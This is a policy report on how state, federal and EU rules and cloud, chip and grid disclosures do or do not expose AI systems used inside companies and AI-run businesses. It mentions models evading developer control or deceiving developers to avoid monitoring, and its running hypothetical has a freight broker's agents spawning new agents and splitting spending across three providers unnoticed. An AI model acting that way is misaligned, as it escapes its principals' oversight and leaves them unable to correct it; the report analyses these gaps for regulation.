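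## Reports on AI used inside the companies that build it

The federal reports that lapsed in 2025 mainly covered how laboratories trained their models. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that also cover how developers use their own models internally, including models they have not released.

AI laboratories are the closest large example of organizations handing core work to AI. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, collected statements by the people who run them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI wrote about 90 percent of the company's code and that Claude was playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". Sam Altman of OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. Writing code is different from deciding what to build, so a laboratory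 could reach these figures and still be firmly under human direction.

An AI agent inside a laboratory may be able to read the company's code, change experimental software, start training runs and call on other AI systems. For research, companies often use "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request. Mistakes can spread, because the models a laboratory uses internally help shape the ones it later sells. Only employees see an internal system, so customers, researchers and journalists can't find its faults as they do with a released product. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug companies, which submit their trial plans to the regulator before testing begins.

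### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is the narrower law that Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning and other later changes count toward the total, which closes the loophole that the BIS proposal left for developers that train in stages. Large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, have the heaviest duties. They must produce four kinds of document.

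| Document | Main content | Who receives it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | How the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, including from internal use | The public | Yearly review; changes published within 30 days |
| Transparency report | A model's intended uses, risk assessments and any outside evaluation | The public | On releasing a new or substantially changed model |
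| Internal-use summary | Assessments of catastrophic risk from the company's use of its own models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
| Incident report | What happened, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

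The framework must explain how the company reviews a model's risks before deciding to use it "extensively internally". It must also cover the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. The company has to follow its framework and may not make materially false statements about doing so, although the law excuses reasonable mistakes made in good faith. The law protects employees responsible for safety risks if they report a serious danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

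This requirement comes closer to addressing drift than the ownership, trading or foreign-agent rules do, but it covers only catastrophic risk. The law defines that as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

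Suppose AI agents at a laboratory propose each day's experiments, and the researchers gradually stop reading the list before they approve it. After a year, the agents are in effect choosing the research program. The laboratory could still truthfully report a low catastrophic risk, because the researchers gave up control without the agents evading it, and no single incident is expected.

The definition of a critical safety incident is just as narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. Deception by a model can count without an injury, but only if it was meant to subvert the developer's controls, happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's computers and did $5 million of damage might meet none of these conditions.

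### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois governor signed a third law on July 6, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both laws closely follow California's.

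| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years | Not a headline feature |
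| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* starts the 72-hour reporting period once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its decision about whether one did. In New York, a developer needs the agreement of the state office that receives internal-use summaries to file them less often than every three months, whereas California lets the developer choose any reasonable schedule.

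New York also requires large developers to register and update their details. A privately held developer must list every beneficial owner of 5 percent or more, information that FinCEN no longer collects from US companies. But the act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts universities' academic research. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that it also lacks California's whistleblower protections.

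In Illinois, summaries of internal-use risk go to the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls independent audits the law's most significant addition. The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The law sets standards for auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. Developers must publish a redacted copy of the audit report and send it to the state, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm.

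An auditor can find that a laboratory skipped a review it committed to in its framework. But a laboratory that committed to very little can pass the audit without supervising its agents closely.

### The European code and internal models

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies that sign it can meet them. The Act applies when a developer places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper argue that this covers most internal models in operational use, even though these models stay inside the company. Under the Act, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, which includes putting it into service for the developer's "own use". The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think the exemption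 would not cover using AI to speed up commercial model development.

For the most capable models, the code requires developers to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. Developers must submit the detailed safety report, which includes test results and describes what the model can do, when they place the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for internal models, regulators mainly receive the safety framework, a high-level description of the company's procedures. A regulator could use the Act's broad reading of "placed on the market" to demand the detailed report too, but the limits of that reading are untested.

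### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper compared the California, New York and EU rules with a 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, and found three gaps.

The federal bill defines deploying a system as giving access to someone outside the company. Its ban on unsafe deployment therefore would not apply to a powerful system that a developer built and used only to automate its own research, though the developer might have to hand over documents on request. California and New York explicitly cover internal use but do not define when a model is used "extensively." If twenty engineers started using a model and its use spread to the whole company over six months, neither law specifies when that use became extensive.

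**Changes between assessments.** Suppose a company assesses a system in January, then in February starts training it daily on company data and connects it to new tools. By March the system may be much more capable, but if the company judged each change to be minor, none would have triggered a new disclosure. The EU code calls for a new assessment when a developer has reason to think its earlier safety case no longer holds, but the developer makes that judgment. The next quarterly summary might mention the changes, but it summarizes the company's assessment and need not include the test data.

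The federal bill would let the government demand code, training data and model weights, but only for systems officials knew about. A company could run a powerful system internally for years without officials finding out, unless an employee reported it or the company released it. Officials can use New York's register to see which companies to ask, but not what systems those companies are running.

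Kwon and Casper base these findings on a close reading of the rules and do not show that a laboratory has exploited any of the gaps. The second gap matters most for drift, which also builds up through small changes that nobody thinks worth reporting, such as the freight broker's rising payment limits.

A better definition would narrow the first gap, but Kwon and Casper warn that strict rules could burden ordinary experiments, since a laboratory often uses and develops a system at the same time. Regulators could count a model as in extensive use once it can change the company's main code or start training runs without a person approving each action. That test depends on what the model is allowed to do, which a company can look up, rather than on how many people use it.

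### What California's first year has revealed

The public can read the safety frameworks and transparency reports that California requires, but it can learn very little about internal use. The internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff who need them. Incident reports are exempt too. According to a California Legislature analysis of SB 53, the office must publish yearly anonymized information about incidents from January 1, 2027. That report need not describe the internal-use summaries, so outsiders still may not learn how many developers filed summaries or whether officials asked about them.

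*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, is the best available account of how SB 53 is being put into practice. It describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy: companies design their own safety practices and disclose them, and the government checks their claims. The report came out in November 2026, a year after the law passed, and still advises California on basic matters such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. It also recommends that the state make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

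### Proposals in Congress

Three federal bills would go further than the state laws. The oldest, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act (LessWrong, *Congress moves at tech pace*). The version introduced in July 2026 would have required developers to publish risk-management frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, with duties that depended on their size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, is still a discussion draft.

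Hashim and colleagues compared the three in early December.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet government standards before internal or external use |

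The SAFE AI draft would do the most about internal use. Its evaluators would test a model before the company started using it, so the government would no longer depend on the company's summary. The Commerce Department's AI center could also order developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", and Hashim thinks this power would allow the center to ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would let states adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

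Small differences in wording could change what these bills require developers to disclose. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the Great American AI Act draft, unlike the state laws, would have made developers report some incidents that had not yet harmed anyone. But the draft left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring. A good definition of a reportable incident for detecting drift would include both.

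None of the bills is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. Two of the three measures Hashim compared appeared in their current form only around the start of December.

### Disclosing AI's share of AI research

In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the disclosures would give Washington a closer look at AI's role in that work. Unlike SB 53's summaries, they would not depend on a company first deciding that its internal use of AI might cause a catastrophe.

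Its value would depend on what the companies had to count. Amodei's 90 percent figure is easy to understand but reveals little about who is in charge. A laboratory whose engineers read every line that AI writes has more control than one where AI writes half as much and nobody reads it. More useful figures would be the number of code changes that went into use without a person reading them and the number of training runs that began without a person's approval. Companies could take both figures from their own records, and an auditor could check a sample. The figures could still mislead if engineers approved changes without reading them, so the auditor would have to ask a few engineers to explain changes they had approved.

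### The White House accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary White House accord on AI in September 2026, and in December they agreed on dates for carrying it out. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
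- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Under the accord, the companies are due to hire auditors a year before Illinois begins to require audits. But the accord doesn't set a date for the auditors to finish, and a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. Illinois regulates who may serve as an auditor and makes developers publish a redacted report. The accord's main advantage is speed, since the companies may have auditors long before any of the federal bills could take effect.

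### Objections to the laboratory rules

R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that SB 53's detailed transparency reports could reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses and impose heavy compliance burdens. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, made a similar complaint about the audits and data sharing in the draft Great American AI Act.

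The cost argument is weak against the state laws because their main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The need to protect confidential information is a better reason for caution, though California and New York both let developers redact what they publish. That concern is stronger for the SAFE AI draft, which would put government staff inside the laboratories.

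Others object that the state laws demand too little. Kwon and Casper point out that neither California nor New York has a way to check whether a company's summary matches what happens inside it. A company can be penalized for a false summary only if someone discovers that it is false. Employees are best placed to do so, but laboratories will have fewer of them if agents take over their work. John Bailey, in American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), defends required transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable argument for publishing frameworks, but it does not explain why regulators should accept summaries they cannot check.

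PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) noted that the Great American AI Act draft focused on developers and left most companies that deploy AI outside its direct scope, as the state laws also do. Focusing on developers makes sense for catastrophic risk, since a few laboratories build the most capable models, and it spares millions of small firms a disclosure form they would struggle to complete. But drift can happen at any company that gives agents enough authority.

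The freight broker files nothing under these laws. It has never trained a model, and its $40 million in revenue is far below the states' $500 million threshold. The laboratory that supplies its models must assess the risks of its own internal use, but not how the broker supervises its agents. The laboratory would have to report a critical safety incident involving one of its frontier models, even at a customer's business, but unexplained contractors and rising computing bills fall far short of that definition. If the agents run on the laboratory's servers, its records may show more about what they are doing than the director's weekly summary does, but none of these laws requires anyone to review those records.

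## Cloud customer identification and accounts operated by AI agents

AI agents run on computers, which most companies rent from a cloud provider. The provider can see how much computing a customer uses and when the bill jumps, so it could file useful third-party reports on AI-run organizations if it knows who the customer is. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a business to identify its customers before or while serving them. US banks have followed such rules for decades. The Commerce Department proposed one for cloud providers in January 2024 but has not adopted it. A narrower rule, aimed at Chinese companies that rent AI chips abroad, took effect on November 19, 2026.

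### The 2024 proposal

The proposal began as a measure against hackers who rent US servers so that their attacks seem to come from inside the country. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to require cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. Commerce asked the industry for its views that September. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added duties for foreign resellers, as the law firm Akin explains in *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*.

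The draft rule from the Department of Commerce (2024) covered any US provider that rents out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software. It included free trials. Each provider would have needed a written customer identification program that worked as follows:

1. Before opening an account, the provider finds out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. These include citizens, permanent residents, companies formed in the United States and anyone located there.
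2. From a foreign customer or owner, it collects a name, address, email, phone number and payment details. It also logs the internet address and time each time someone uses or administers the account.
3. It checks the customer's identity against documents or other sources. If the check fails, it refuses, restricts or closes the account.
4. It keeps the records for at least two years after the account closes or someone last uses it.
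5. Every year it certifies the program to Commerce and reports how many foreign accounts it has not verified.

Providers would have kept the customer files until investigators asked for them. Commerce could have exempted providers that ran a good enough program to detect abuse.

Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have had to run the same checks. If a US provider knew that a reseller had not fixed its failings, the provider would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

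The draft would also have required a provider to tell Commerce within 15 days about any deal that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model capable of aiding cyberattacks. The report would have covered the customer's owners, the expected number of computing operations, the training dates and chips, and the security of the finished model. Biden's order required similar reports from developers, but under the draft the company renting out the computers would have filed them. Commerce planned to define the technical threshold later.

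The draft also gave the commerce secretary two "special measures". The secretary could ban or restrict accounts from a country where many people used US cloud services for cyberattacks, or accounts held by a particular foreign person who did so. A hacker can rent a new server in minutes, but providers would have had at least 180 days to comply.

Commerce took comments until April 29, 2024, and has not issued a final rule. In 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, which removed much of the legal basis for the training reports and reseller duties. His own 2021 order remained in place, so Commerce could still finish the part on identifying customers.

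Even if the rule had been finalized, it would have revealed almost nothing about the freight broker. The company is a Delaware corporation and its director lives in the United States, so the provider would have established that both were US persons and stopped at the first step. Further checks would not have distinguished the well-supervised version of the company from the drifted one, because the draft rule used the ownership registry's tests.

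### Renting the chips a company cannot buy

US export rules have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but for most of that time a Chinese company could rent the same chips in another country. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

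Pressure to close this gap grew after US officials came to suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing Nvidia chips to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center outside the United States if the supplier knows that the center will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by people in those countries.

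Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule treats computing as significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 working with 16-bit numbers has a TPP of about 16,000. With 8-bit numbers, the chip is twice as fast but the numbers are half as long, so its TPP is the same, whereas the choice of format could make a difference under Biden's cluster threshold.

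| Nvidia chip | Speed with 16-bit numbers, in trillions of operations per second | TPP | Chips needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | About 1,000 | About 16,000 | About 750 |
| B200 | About 2,250 | About 36,000 | About 333 |

At $2 an hour each, 750 H100s cost about $13 million a year. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, they would take just over a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The threshold is therefore far below the size of the clusters developers use for the largest training runs, and less than a hundredth of Biden's cluster threshold.

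The rule counts chips in linked data centers together, meaning sites that share work and data over a network as if they were one. Suppose two data centers in Malaysia each rent 500 H100s to a Chinese company. Each provides 8,000,000 TPP, which is below the threshold. If they are linked, the total is 16,000,000 and the license requirement applies.

Under the rule, a customer's nationality also depends on where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. If a Singapore firm rents the chips and its ultimate parent is based in Shenzhen, the firm counts as a Chinese customer. This works only if the data center operator can identify the parent, which depends on the kind of ownership information that FinCEN has stopped collecting from US companies.

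Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days from November 19 to get a license. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers smuggling likely. US-headquartered companies are exempt from that requirement if the supplier files reports, which Stan says are monthly.

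The same rule repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Biden administration had issued it in its last days to create a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and control the weights of some models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already made customer checks a condition for some sales. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a company applying in January or later to sell H200s to China must show that the buyer has strict know-your-customer (KYC) procedures. The company must also list remote users in China, Russia and six other places. Cloud KYC therefore exists in US law, but as part of export control, to find out which country a customer answers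 to.

The November rule changed behavior quickly. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that chip sellers now refuse to supply smaller cloud companies that rent any capacity to Chinese firms, although the threshold would allow some. Nanos and colleagues, writing for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

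The freight broker is far from meeting these conditions. Its $1.2 million would pay for about 68 H100s running all year, which is 9 percent of the threshold, and it has no foreign parent.

### What a provider learns at sign-up

Suppose Commerce extended the 2024 proposal to American customers, and the freight broker's AI agents applied for an account with a second cloud provider. The table shows each stage of the application, from the company's name to the account's first month of use.

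| Step | What the provider can verify | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Company | The corporation exists and is in good standing in Delaware | Who makes its decisions |
| Owner | The director is a real person and her driver's license is valid | Whether she knows about the application |
| Payment | The company's card works | Who decided to spend the money |
| Contact details | Someone or something answers the email and phone | Whether a human does |
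| Login | The password or access key is correct | Who or what is using it |
| Use | How much computing the account uses, and when | What the work is for, and whether the director would approve |

The agents could complete nearly all of this themselves. They have the certificate of incorporation, the company card and a scan of the director's license from an earlier application, and everything they submit would be true. They are authorized to rent computing, so they would not be impersonating the director.

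A live face check would interrupt them. British company directors now have to pass one, and banks often use such checks for online accounts. The director would have to look into her phone's camera, so she would at least find out that someone was opening an account in her company's name. In the drifted version, she might do this as routinely as she approves everything else, but a screen that named the provider and the monthly spending limit would give her a reason to ask about the account. The 2024 draft did not require face checks and let each provider choose its own method.

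After sign-up, the provider checks credentials. Cloud companies issue access keys, long codes that a program can use in place of a password, so that software can start and stop servers without a person present. A correct key works no matter who or what sends it.

Providers can often guess that an agent is operating an account. Commands may arrive at all hours, in bursts too fast for anyone to type, and the bill may include access to an AI model. The logs in the 2024 draft would have captured some of these signs for foreign customers. But ordinary scripts have produced similar activity for twenty years, and the well-supervised freight broker's account would look equally automated.

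### What banks found out about their customers

US banks have had to verify new customers' identities since 2003. Since 2018 they have also had to ask most companies to name anyone who owns at least 25 percent of the business and one person with significant responsibility for managing it. Banks may generally rely on a company's answers about ownership unless they have a reason to doubt them.

In synthetic identity fraud, criminals get past identity checks by inventing a person. They combine a real Social Security number, often a child's, with a false name and date of birth, then build up a credit history for the invented person. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) cited an estimate that this cost US lenders $6 billion in 2016, and a finding that ordinary fraud models missed 85 to 95 percent of likely synthetic applicants. Since 2020 banks have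 been able to ask the Social Security Administration whether a name, number and birth date match, which makes the crudest versions of this fraud harder.

Shell companies are a different problem because they are real companies. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms around the world that set up companies. Nearly half of the replies contained no request for proper identification, and 22 percent contained no request for any identity documents. A bank that opened an account for a company set up this way would have genuine incorporation papers but little way of knowing who was behind the company.

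TD Bank's case is the closest to the freight broker's. The bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to failing to maintain adequate controls against money laundering and agreed to pay about $3 billion. According to the Justice Department, one network moved more than $470 million through TD, largely by depositing cash in accounts held by nominees. The nominees were real people with genuine documents. The evidence was in the deposits, which sometimes exceeded $1 million in a day. Branch employees noticed them, but the bank failed to act.

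Cloud providers could conclude from this that they would learn more by watching an account than by checking a passport. But a launderer's deposits looked strange for the business listed on the form. The freight broker's computing bill might look normal, since a company with $40 million in revenue can easily have a good reason to spend $1.2 million on computing.

Monitoring accounts also produces many reports. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, the median bank among those that tracked responses heard back from law enforcement on only 4 percent of its suspicious activity reports. That figure understates how often investigators use the reports, because they can search them without contacting the bank, but cloud providers would probably generate many reports that nobody read.

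### Proposals to identify agents

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed KYC for AI computing in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), a few months before Commerce published its draft. They wanted providers to verify customers who rented enough computing to train the most advanced models, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. They argued that cloud access gives officials finer control than a ban on selling chips, because a provider can cut off one customer without affecting the rest. A high threshold would also spare most customers the paperwork, but it would exclude the freight broker.

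Other researchers have proposed identifying the agents themselves. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a chat session or a working agent. Anyone dealing with the agent could use the identifier to look up facts such as which model it runs on and whether it has been involved in incidents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Chan and another group of colleagues, combines identifiers with real-time monitoring and activity logs, and suggests that cloud providers could help apply these measures to agents that people run on their own.

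An identifier would let a cloud provider distinguish two of the freight broker's agents that share one access key. The provider could see that the pricing agent started twelve new agents in March and that none of them has used a freight system. But the identifier gives the names of the agent and the company responsible for it, and both would be correct in the drifted version.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes that a user sign a digital credential stating what an agent may do on her behalf. A website or provider can check the credential before accepting the agent's commands. The proposal builds on the technology that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. The credential could have an expiry date and a spending limit, and the provider would refuse any request made after that date or above that limit.

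In a well-supervised organization, the director would sign a narrow credential and see a request whenever an agent needed broader permissions. If supervision had weakened, she could sign a credential that said "operate the business" and renew it every January, and the provider would then hold a valid signature for everything the agents did. An outsider could still read how broad the credential is and when she last changed it.

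US standards work is at an early stage. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. In a concept paper that month, its cybersecurity center asked how companies should identify agents, limit their authority and link their actions to the humans who authorized them. NIST's standards are usually voluntary for private companies, but large customers and insurers often expect suppliers to follow them. A common format would let a regulator compare records from several cloud providers.

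### Privacy, cost and a world full of agents

KYC rules make many companies hold documents that thieves want. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said hackers had obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users through a company that handled its customer support. Some of those users had sent the photos to prove their age. A KYC rule for cloud services would leave copies of passports with providers of every size, along with logs of when and where customers worked. Dissidents and journalists who rent servers abroad have good reason to fear such logs.

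Identity checks burden small customers and small providers most, because small providers can't absorb the work as easily as the largest ones. Under the 2024 draft, a student in Nairobi who wanted a free trial of a US server would have had to prove her identity first, while a foreign competitor might not have required it. Checking identity only above a spending threshold would remove most of this burden, and a free trial cannot support a business run by agents for long anyway.

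The chip sellers' reaction to the November rule suggests another drawback. When the penalty for serving the wrong customer is severe and the checks are uncertain, companies refuse whole groups of customers, as banks have long done with money-transfer firms. Providers held responsible for "AI-run" accounts might turn away small companies with few employees but close human supervision.

Providers would also have trouble deciding whom to refuse, because so many legitimate customers use agents. Suppose a provider has 100,000 business accounts, of which 90,000 use agents and 100 have drifted. If it flags every account that uses agents, it will catch all 100, but only one flagged account in 900 will have drifted. Even if it finds a much better sign, which appears in 95 percent of drifted accounts and 5 percent of the others, it will flag 5,090 accounts, of which 95, or about one in 54, will have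 drifted.

Those numbers are too poor to justify closing accounts or reporting customers to the government, but they could justify a phone call. If the freight broker's computing bill doubled, the provider could call the director on a number it had verified separately, tell her what the account was running and ask whether she had approved it. The director of a well-supervised broker could explain the bill, but the director of one that had drifted would be hearing about some of the agents for the first time.

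The call would work less well if the agents split the growth among three providers, as they have in the drifted version. Each provider would see a customer spending perhaps $400,000 a year, with no sudden jump, much as each of Archegos's banks saw only its own swaps with the firm. No US rule requires cloud providers to combine their records on a domestic customer.

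## Electricity connection requests as evidence of hidden computing

A cloud provider can report on customers who rent its chips, but a company that owns its chips has no provider to report on it. A large data center can use as much electricity as a small city, and its owner usually has to request that power from a utility long before the servers start running. Officials could use these requests to find computing sites that don't appear in any other filing.

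### How a data center gets power

Procedures differ between utilities, but most large connections follow the same steps:

1. The customer tells the utility where the site is, how much power it will need at its peak and how quickly its demand will grow.
2. The utility and the regional grid operator study whether the existing lines and power plants can supply it. The customer usually pays for this study.
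3. The customer signs an agreement, provides financial security and pays for some of the new equipment.
4. The utility builds the connection, installs meters and starts supplying power.

A utility needs the information in a connection request to plan the grid and avoid paying for lines that nobody uses. It has little reason to ask what a customer's servers will do.

### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas made some of this disclosure mandatory in June 2025 with Senate Bill 6. The law applies to new or expanded connections of 75 megawatts (MW) or more at a single site, about the average use of 60,000 US homes. The state's utility commission can lower this threshold.

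Legislators worried about duplicate requests. A developer planning one data center may ask five utilities for power and build wherever it gets an answer first, while all five plan for the same project. Under the law, a large customer must tell its utility about any other "substantially similar" request that, if approved, would make the customer change, delay or withdraw its request to that utility. The customer can withhold or anonymize competitively sensitive details, according to the Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill.

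An earlier version of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* would have required developers to disclose their other connection requests "inside or outside this state". The version that passed covers only requests elsewhere in Texas, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*. A developer choosing between Texas and Oklahoma therefore does not have to disclose its Oklahoma request.

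Customers must also disclose backup generators that can supply at least half of the site's demand. In a grid emergency, the operator can order customers to run those generators or cut their electricity use, according to the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025). The law also requires proof that the customer owns, leases or otherwise controls the land, a study fee of at least $100,000, and financial security for each megawatt requested, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. The commission voted on March 12, 2026, to publish a draft of the detailed rules, according to Boldt's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*.

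### How much of the Texas queue is real

In June 2026, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, had connection requests for 438 gigawatts, almost 90 percent of it for data centers (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). By early August the estimate had risen to 474 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*), more than five times ERCOT's record demand of 91.1 gigawatts.

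Much of the queue is speculative, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much. Howland's *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* (2026) reports that James Burke, chief executive of the power company Vistra, said speculation by developers had inflated queues across the country and "especially in ERCOT". The best clue comes from Oncor, the utility that serves Dallas, which had about 312 gigawatts of large requests at the end of September, including 293 gigawatts for data centers, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026). Oncor put 45 gigawatts, about a seventh of the total, into ERCOT's first joint study, and some of that was already running. The rest may include real projects that were not ready, so this ratio gives only a rough idea of how many requests are serious.

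On August 3, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center request in the state's interconnection queue and paused new data center connections. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reports that developers could lose access to the grid if they do not disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community. The research firm BNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

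Texas is asking developers who owns their projects, as FinCEN once asked most US companies. Being denied a grid connection is a stronger penalty than FinCEN's daily fines, because a data center without power is worth very little. However, utilities are imperfect gatekeepers because they usually earn a return on what they build, which gives them a reason to welcome large requests. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) lists the utility profit model among the obstacles to screening out speculative projects.

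### Federal rules in 2026

In October 2025 the energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, to consider new rules for connecting large users. FERC responded in June 2026 by ordering regional grid operators to fix their own rules, which was less than the administration wanted (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*). The operators filed their plans in November. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, proposed a one-year review that would study large users and new power plants together (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). The operators' plans mostly concern the speed and cost of connections.

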